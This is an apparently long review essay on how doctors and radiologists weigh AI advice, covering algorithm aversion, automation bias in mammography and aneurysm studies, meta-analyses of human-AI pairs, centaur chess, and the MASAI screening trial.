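CheXpert dates from 2019 and isn't superhuman by the strict definition, since about a fifth of the radiologists beat it. Radiologists would presumably lose more by underweighting a better AI.

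*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 radiologists to see who benefited most. Across 15 kinds of finding, average accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy also gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation in calibration. This is plausible, because someone who misjudges her own reliability can't properly compare it with the AI's. However, the association was weak and lost statistical significance in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

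### GPT-4 and the doctors who didn't benefit

CheXpert automatically gave radiologists a list of probabilities. Doctors have to ask a chatbot for advice, so they can also miss useful advice by not asking. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Both groups could use their normal resources, such as medical reference sites and Google.

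The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were based on real patients and had never been publicly released. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored every part of these answers.

The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, an estimated 16 points better than the doctors without it. The 16-point estimate is based on only three runs through the six cases and has a wide interval, from 2 to 30 points.

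The trial doesn't show whether the doctors saw the right answers and rejected them. They didn't record a diagnosis before consulting GPT-4, so nobody can calculate how much its advice changed their diagnoses.

The doctors may also have used the tool poorly, which is the explanation Goh and colleagues discuss most. The researchers had carefully developed the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own. Nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such a program at most once before. Doctors who used such programs more than once a month seemed to gain about 5 points from access to GPT-4 and the others nothing, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

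The scoring could also have favoured GPT-4 because it rewarded complete lists of evidence. A language model produces these in seconds, while a doctor with several cases to finish may cut them short. On the final diagnosis alone, the doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with those without it. The confidence interval was 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

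The saved conversations could help separate these explanations. If the correct diagnosis often appeared on the screen but not in the doctor's answer, the doctors were discounting it. If it rarely appeared, their prompts were poor. A trial could also record each doctor's own diagnosis and then show every doctor the AI's answer to the researchers' prompt.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched the peer-reviewed literature in July and August 2026 and found no other randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. The figures of 76%, 74% and 92% therefore come from one small trial of a model that is now far out of date. The trial is worth repeating with a current model, which would probably depend less on careful prompting. If doctors still fell far short of the model alone, poor prompting would be a less likely reason.

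### Advice that experts can't check

Doctors may also discount advice because they can't see what it is based on. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* by following diagnostic radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate bone age from X-rays.

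The AI tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons. This left the radiologists less certain, with no guidance on what to look at again. Radiologists in only one of the three departments regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements, and they worked to understand how those results related to what they had seen themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments looked at the results and mostly set them aside.

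A field study of three departments can't show that the lack of reasons caused this, since the tools and the tasks differed too. But that explanation fits the findings of Agarwal and colleagues. A radiologist who sees only a probability can't tell whether it is based on something she hadn't noticed or on the same shadow she saw.

Advice is easier to use when an expert can check it on the spot. During a colonoscopy, software can mark a suspected growth on the screen, and the doctor can look there again. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

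Experience also seems to reduce discounting. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the flags and others almost none.

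This is the opposite of what happened in the laboratory, where seeing a model perform made people less willing to use it. Feedback may explain the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer after every forecast, so each error was obvious, but a radiologist who disagrees with the AI about a clot often never finds out whether the AI was right.

The fall from 30% to 12% could therefore mean that radiologists looked again at the flagged scans and learned that the AI was usually correct, or that they got tired of disagreeing with it. Agreement rates would look the same in both cases. Patient mortality didn't change, but this doesn't show which explanation is right either, because mortality depends on much more than how radiologists respond to the AI.

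Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at cases where radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the radiologists' overrides were probably mistakes, but a real clot can also shrink or dissolve with treatment by then.

### When discounting is reasonable

An expert is right to discount advice when the machine's record doesn't apply to the cases at hand. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals were already using the model when researchers tested it independently and found an AUC of only 0.63. Doctors who gave its warnings little weight were behaving sensibly, but they would have looked averse to algorithms to an observer who knew only the developer's claims. A hospital should therefore measure how well a tool works on its own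 patients before blaming its doctors for ignoring it.

Experts also have good reason to discount advice when they have information the AI lacks, such as the clinical history in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. A cough, for example, makes it more likely that a cloudy patch on the X-ray is pneumonia. A general feeling that this patient is different is a much weaker reason, and clinicians were already giving it in Meehl's day.

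An expert should also consider how confident a model's prediction is. Radiologists working alone did better than CheXpert when it gave middling probabilities. When it gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. Radiologists should therefore have relied more on its confident negatives and less on its uncertain predictions. Averaging the weight they gave its predictions across all cases would have hidden both errors.

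One mistake is usually a poor reason to discount a tool with a long record. If the tool has been right in 900 of 1,000 comparable cases, another error lowers its measured accuracy only from 90% to 89.9%. An error by a new tool should count for much more. Experts should also count their own errors in the same way, but participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments did not.

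## When experts accept a wrong answer from the machine

Experts can also give a machine's answer too much weight. Psychologists first studied this in aviation, because pilots relied on automated systems for warnings and diagnoses long before most doctors did.

### False fire warnings and missed faults

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues distinguished two kinds of automation bias, errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of looking for information. A commission error is acting on a false output, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire message. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't report it.

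Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulator trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. It also reports an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it did far worse than those who relied on their instruments alone.

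*Automation*, a summary of the research, compares responses to the same events with and without an aid. It concludes that having the aid, rather than general complacency, caused the omission errors, since people without one didn't make the same errors. When the aid worked, people who had it did modestly better, so an aid can help a little most of the time and still occasionally do a lot of harm.

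### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

The best-known medical experiment is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories help decide what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

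| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but even these radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

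Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with readings done without AI. The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists therefore may not all be due to wrong advice. If they would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

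Besides following too much bad advice, the radiologists failed to use some of the good advice. All three groups gave a wrong category in nearly a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right. If the averages in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group rated 62% correctly, the middle group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, which is better than the inexperienced and middle groups did.

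Sánchez gives several reasons not to apply the figures directly to clinical practice. The system was simulated, no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases. Fewer errors should cause less total harm. But a radiologist who has seen a system make one mistake in a hundred cases has less reason to check its next answer than one who has seen it make thirty, and so could be more likely to accept each error.

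The researchers also chose which suggestions would be wrong, so the errors weren't distributed like a real system's. A real system will make some errors on images that are difficult for people too, which makes those errors harder to catch, and others that will look absurd to any radiologist.

Sánchez describes a more reassuring Swedish trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, against 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which would include many that both the AI and the radiologist had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). Some radiologists may still have overlooked cancers because the AI did, but the extra detections seem to have made up for it.

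### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested commercial software that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software itself had wrongly marked at least one spot as an aneurysm, such as a normal loop in a blood vessel.

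The researchers compared how the radiologists rated the same spots with and without the false alarm. Three beginners rated an aneurysm as "certainly absent" in 19 of 30 ratings without the software and in 7 with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. Three moderately experienced radiologists gave 18 "certainly absent" ratings without the software and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three very experienced neuroradiologists gave 19 such ratings both times.

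Even without the software, the most experienced group had some doubt about 11 of the 30. A study without unaided readings could have attributed that doubt to the AI. The same problem affects *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with radiology residents. It counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although residents might have made some of those mistakes without the AI.

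It isn't clear why the most experienced radiologists resisted false alarms here but often followed wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment. It may be because a neuroradiologist can follow a vessel through the scan and see that it is just a loop, whereas a radiologist has less to check when an AI suggests a neighbouring BI-RADS category. But with only three people in the group, the difference could also be due to chance.

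Trusting the software also helped the beginners, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The radiologists agreed that missing an aneurysm is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

False alarms would be a bigger burden in practice, because only about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues consider a system that detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy people. Only about one in ten of its alarms would be real. (The paper gives 11.3%, the ratio of true alarms to false ones.) Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted it. An expert can therefore appear to show automation bias without having believed the machine.

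Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very few aneurysms, so they worried little about missed ones. The experiment didn't test whether they were right to worry so little, because the software hadn't missed an aneurysm in any of the scans.

### Cancers the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

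This is a large fall for such experienced readers, but automation bias may not explain all of it. The reading with AI always came second, and the readers also became less suspicious of healthy breasts. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious without AI. The AI marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 10 to 35 out of 100, and only two readers marked anything when they saw its results. The low scores may have reassured the readers. They may also have become less inclined to call anything cancer the second time, which would lower both detection and false alarms.

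The eye-tracking data don't establish why readers missed so many more cancers. When readers looked at the cancers the AI had missed, their gaze settled on a spot 0.44 times per second, down from 0.47. That 6% drop seems too small to explain the extra misses, so readers probably looked at some of the tumours and judged them harmless.

A larger Swedish experiment fits that explanation. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it, and found 16 they had missed. They also recalled 53 healthy women for further tests, down from 124.

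The individual readers dropped an earlier suspicion 168 times and added a new one only six times. Dropping it was correct in 111 cases. In ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, fewer false recalls could be worth a slight loss of detection. But in the other 57 cases, about a third, the readers dropped a correct suspicion because the AI disagreed.

### Training and explanations

Doctors who have learned how AI fails may still accept its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of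 the six recommendations.

Physicians offered unaltered AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those offered bad advice in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had good advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

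The trial doesn't show that the training was useless. As Sánchez points out, it had no untrained group, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. It also had no group without AI, so part of the difference between the groups comes from the good advice that only one of them received.

Explanations are another popular safeguard. If an AI shows which part of an image led to its answer, a doctor should be able to notice when it has used the wrong part. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

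The clinicians first judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

| Model | Change from baseline without explanations, percentage points | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
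| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by only 2.3 points, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Some gave the clinicians a clear warning by showing that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

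Without explanations, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. So even fairly rare failures can cancel out the benefit of a model that usually helps only a little.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, also found that radiologists tended to follow AI suggestions, right or wrong, even when given explanations or warnings. Across two experiments, 92 radiologists rated 15 mammograms. The AI made one suggestion for each breast, and 8 of the 30 were wrong. Some radiologists saw explanations, either heatmaps, which colour the areas that supposedly led to the suggestion, or a list of relevant features. Others watched a video beforehand about the pitfalls of medical AI.

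A small study from Milan suggests the opposite. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the recommendations before deciding, they followed the wrong ones in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them.

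The heatmaps may have worked better here because of how the researchers created the errors. They changed the recommendation, but the heatmap apparently still came from the original model, so a radiologist could have noticed that the two didn't match. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap shows the evidence behind the mistake and may make it more convincing. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice before they saw the heatmaps.

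### Trust, order and a shorter search

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the system credible, and Kim and colleagues showed their radiologists five correct detections before the test. Trusting a system after a start like that is reasonable. Someone who at first thought every accuracy rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after ten correct answers in a row, expect the system to be right about 92% of the time. A system that is right only 70% of the time would give ten correct answers in a row in about 3% of attempts.

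The mistake is to keep trusting the machine as much when its answers get worse. But without feedback, the radiologists could notice the decline only if they disagreed with a suggestion and were confident they were right.

The order may also matter, because a doctor who sees the AI's suggestion first doesn't start from an independent view. In the aneurysm study, the researchers told radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research in which a poor detection program did more harm when its marks were visible from the start than when they appeared after a first reading. But the Milan study found almost no difference. Radiologists changed their own decision to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, and followed a wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. Forming a view first may not help much if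 the radiologist isn't very sure of it.

Experts can also search less when AI gives them a suggestion. Radiologists in the aneurysm study took 136 seconds per scan with AI and 179 without it, and several said the software encourages complacency. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, readers with AI looked more at the areas it had flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved. The tool is meant to direct attention this way, but readers then have less chance of finding a cancer in an area the AI hasn't marked.

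Sometimes an expert sees the evidence but trusts the machine more than their own reading of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their answers after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Such agreement makes a doctor more confident without adding any evidence from the image.

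Experts also accept wrong answers from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount under either label.

### Why radiologists make both mistakes

Radiologists in one experiment gave an AI's predictions only about a quarter of the weight appropriate for independent evidence, yet radiologists in the experiments above often accepted wrong answers. Both findings can be true because even a small change in a doctor's estimate can reverse a close decision. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five professional societies, warns about both automation bias and algorithmic aversion.

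Suppose a radiologist recalls women for more tests when she thinks their chance of cancer is above 5%. She puts the chance at 6% for one woman and 15% for another. The AI finds nothing suspicious in either. This is independent evidence that should divide each woman's odds of cancer by five, but the radiologist gives it a quarter of its proper weight, so she divides the odds by only about 1.5. Her estimates fall to about 4% and 11%, and she recalls only the second woman.

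The radiologist treated the AI's advice the same way in both cases. If the first woman has cancer, the radiologist missed it because she followed the AI, and a researcher would probably call this automation bias. If the second woman is healthy, recalling her looks like algorithm aversion, because giving the AI's advice full weight would have lowered the estimate to about 3%.

In the Swedish readings with AI, the two radiologists were more likely to drop their suspicion of cancer when they were less confident in it. When they had given a mammogram a borderline rating of 3 out of 5, one dropped the suspicion in 30% of cases after seeing the AI's output, and the other in 48%. When they had rated it 5, definitely malignant, one did so once in 75 cases and the other never did. They also dropped their suspicion more often for subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than for calcium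 deposits, which are easier to recognise.

Relying more on advice when unsure makes sense as long as the adviser is better at the hard cases. But if an AI finds the same images difficult, a radiologist who defers when unsure will defer most often where the AI is least reliable. She will also be most likely to overrule it when she is confident, including when she is wrong. A hospital that measures only how often its radiologists agree with the AI will not notice either problem. It would need to measure agreement separately for when the AI is right and when it is wrong, in both easy and difficult cases.

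## Whether expert and machine together beat the machine alone

A study can compare an expert who uses AI with an expert who doesn't, or with the AI working alone. People often confuse the two comparisons. In the small GPT-4 trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored hardly better than doctors who didn't, and well below GPT-4 alone. Complementarity means that an expert and an AI together do better than either alone, which for a superhuman AI means doing better than the AI alone.

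If an expert working with a machine is more accurate than the expert alone but no more accurate than the machine alone, keeping the expert involved doesn't improve accuracy. There may be other reasons to keep the expert, such as a law that requires a human decision or a risk of failures that the test didn't include.

### Averages over hundreds of results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It converted 370 results to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

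| Comparison | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So AI usually helped people, even when they were already better than it was. But when the AI was better, the pair usually did worse than the AI would have done alone. (Taking the higher of two noisy scores as the standard makes it slightly too strict when person and AI are about equal. This matters less when one has a clear lead.)

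In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

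A rough calculation supports this explanation. It assumes that people and the AI made mistakes independently, and that their joint answer was right whenever both were right and wrong whenever both were wrong. Under these assumptions, when only one of them judged a hotel review correctly, people chose the correct answer about 60% of the time. Always following the AI would have been correct in 69% of those cases. With the birds, people chose correctly in about 86% of such cases, while always trusting themselves would have been correct in 61%.

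The type of task mattered too. Pairing people with AI reduced performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (+0.19), but with only 34 results it could have been chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. By 26 October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

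Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can't show whether the person added anything. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually test models that are out of date by publication. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction, and people would find it harder to improve on better models.

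### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess is the best-known case of people improving on a machine that was better than they were. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which both players could consult a computer. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments admitted people, programs and any combination of them. Players called a mixed team a centaur. Two American amateurs with three computers won the first tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had strong programs.

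*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes how a human partner could help a chess program by picking openings that led to promising positions, giving it more time at critical moments, and choosing between moves it rated as equal. It also helped to run several programs and look more closely where they disagreed. Much of this is skill at managing computers rather than at playing chess, which may be why amateurs could win. But people also made operating mistakes and used up time that a program playing alone would have spent calculating.

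*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the move Stockfish rated best. When performances were ranked by average error, the teams did slightly worse than the computers. Teams that usually found the best move but sometimes made a human mistake would produce this pattern.

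By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. In a tournament Nickel directed that year, centaurs had scored 53½ points after 18 of 29 rounds, against 42½ for programs playing alone. They had won 24 games, lost 13 and drawn 59. They had also played White more often, which is an advantage. Adjusted for this, their score was about 54%, a lead of some 30 Elo points. If the two sides were equally strong, luck would produce a split as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

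Twenty of the 24 wins by centaurs (people playing chess with computer help) came with White, and Nickel concludes that the centaurs mainly exploited advantages from the opening. Against one privately developed program on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22. The programs playing alone also relied on opening libraries that people had prepared, so the comparison leaves out part of the human contribution on both sides.

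One game from that tournament shows how a person could still improve on the programs' play, and how easily they could miss the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but his programs rated the position as a draw and he simplified into an equal endgame. His opponent had noticed the strength of the check while watching another program, Komodo, analyse it. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes.

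A program called Zor won a similar tournament in 2017, and the best centaur came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum thread by one of the participants, Ozymandias estimated how well everyone had played after 20 rounds. Among those who had played nearly all the rounds, the two best programs and the three best centaurs were within 13 rating points of one another.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same 112 players in ordinary, centaur (human plus engine) and engine chess tournaments. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, the player's chess rating made almost no difference. Results depended on how well players worked with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or negatively related, to chess strength. The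 players' average rating was about 1,800, against 3,155 for the engines, so the study is weak evidence about what a grandmaster could add.

Correspondence chess gives people the most time to contribute, since games can last for months, and its rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes winning the world championship with only two more wins than losses. One of the wins came from a clerical error. The winner of the fifth championship, held before engines were strong, finished with 12 more wins than losses.

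In an earlier game, Edwards had won by choosing an endgame in which the win was too far off for the engines to find. The engines' top line won a pawn, but it would have let Black block the position and draw. He thinks that since the arrival of neural-network engines, the main hope left of winning is very slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns. He tried this in the world final and drew after 119 moves. According to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025), about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws, and organisers are trying out a scoring system that gives more credit for some draws than for others.

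People may still contribute something in these drawn games, because a slightly better move won't change the result if strong engines almost never lose. But people can no longer show their contribution by winning, as they did in 2005.

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated the effect of a widening gap. Their "human" was Maia, a program trained to play like a person rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. With partners of similar strength, the team scored up to 0.50 points per game against a fixed opponent when a strong chess engine made the choice, compared with 0.40 for Maia alone. The team reached 0.54 when the choice was made by a network trained only to recognise which partner to trust in a given position.

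The gains shrank with stronger versions of Leela. In the two most unequal teams, neither way of choosing improved on Leela alone. A selector that could simulate the opponent's actual replies still gained a lot from Maia's moves. But a selector with that ability would benefit from almost any second suggestion, so this result probably exaggerates how much a weaker partner can help in practice.

### Mammography and colonoscopy

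The strongest clinical evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from randomised trials with real patients. The largest is MASAI, the Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results, and Sánchez gives the earlier figures for detection and workload.

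| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less screen reading to do. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support didn't increase them by more than 20%. The ratio of the AI group to the group without AI was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because that range includes 1, the result doesn't establish a reduction, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the 82 cases with AI, against 93 without it, as fewer missed cancers.

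Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early could still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

The MASAI trial had only two groups, 53,043 women screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. It shows that radiologists did better with AI than without it, but no group had the AI alone decide whom to recall, so the trial can't show what the radiologists added to the AI. They may have dismissed many of its false alarms, some of its correct warnings, or both.

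The researchers could estimate part of the answer from data they already have. They could work out which women in the AI group the AI would have recalled if it had been allowed as many recalls as the radiologists, then count how many of the known cancers it would have caught. This estimate would slightly understate the AI's performance, because it would miss cancers that only the AI suspected and that had not yet caused symptoms.

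In Repici and colleagues' colonoscopy trial, described earlier, software that marks suspicious spots raised detection of adenomas (precancerous growths) by about 14 percentage points. Most of the gain came from growths smaller than 10 mm. The trial didn't measure whether fewer people later developed cancer.

Later results are less impressive. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a 2024 analysis of 44 trials in which detection rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. Experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it, as *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested 1,356 people where detection was already high, and could show only that the software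 did no worse. So the benefit seems to depend on how much the doctors were missing beforehand. (It may also change over time, if routine use makes doctors worse at finding growths unaided.)

The Repici trial had no machine-only group either, and the software couldn't have done the whole job, because it needs a doctor to steer the instrument and remove the growths. It is still unknown whether the doctor's judgement about the marked spots improves on the software's. A study could test this by recording every spot the software marked, including those the doctor dismissed, and having specialists review them all later.

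### Dividing the cases

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, person and AI both judged every case, and the person settled disagreements. The alternative is to decide in advance who handles which cases. Suppose an expert and a machine have these accuracies on yes/no decisions:

| | Routine cases (80%) | Unusual cases (20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% | 60% | 88% |
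| Expert alone | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Machine takes routine cases, expert the rest | 95% | 75% | 91% |

If the expert instead saw the machine's answer every time and settled disagreements no better than chance, they would get 87.5% right, which is worse than the machine alone. To do better than 91%, the expert would have to recognise the machine's errors in individual cases. Dividing the cases requires only a record of who does better on each type, which a hospital can compile from hundreds of past cases. Dividing them also keeps the expert from overruling the machine where it is usually right, and from seeing its answer first where it is often wrong.

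This works only if someone can identify the unusual cases beforehand and the expert is better at them. Cases that are difficult for a machine are often difficult for people too. If the machine improved to 80% on the unusual cases, it should take all of them, and the expert would no longer add any accuracy.

MASAI divided the work differently, using a risk score that the AI gave each mammogram. (In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had earlier tested a system that used a scale from 1 to 10.) One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). If workload means the number of readings, a 44% reduction implies that about 12% of the mammograms had two readers.

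The AI therefore determined how much attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist still judged every one. Dividing attention this way can help even if radiologists are no better than the AI at any type of case. Low-risk mammograms include so few cancers that a second reader will rarely find one, and the same hour is more useful on high-risk mammograms.

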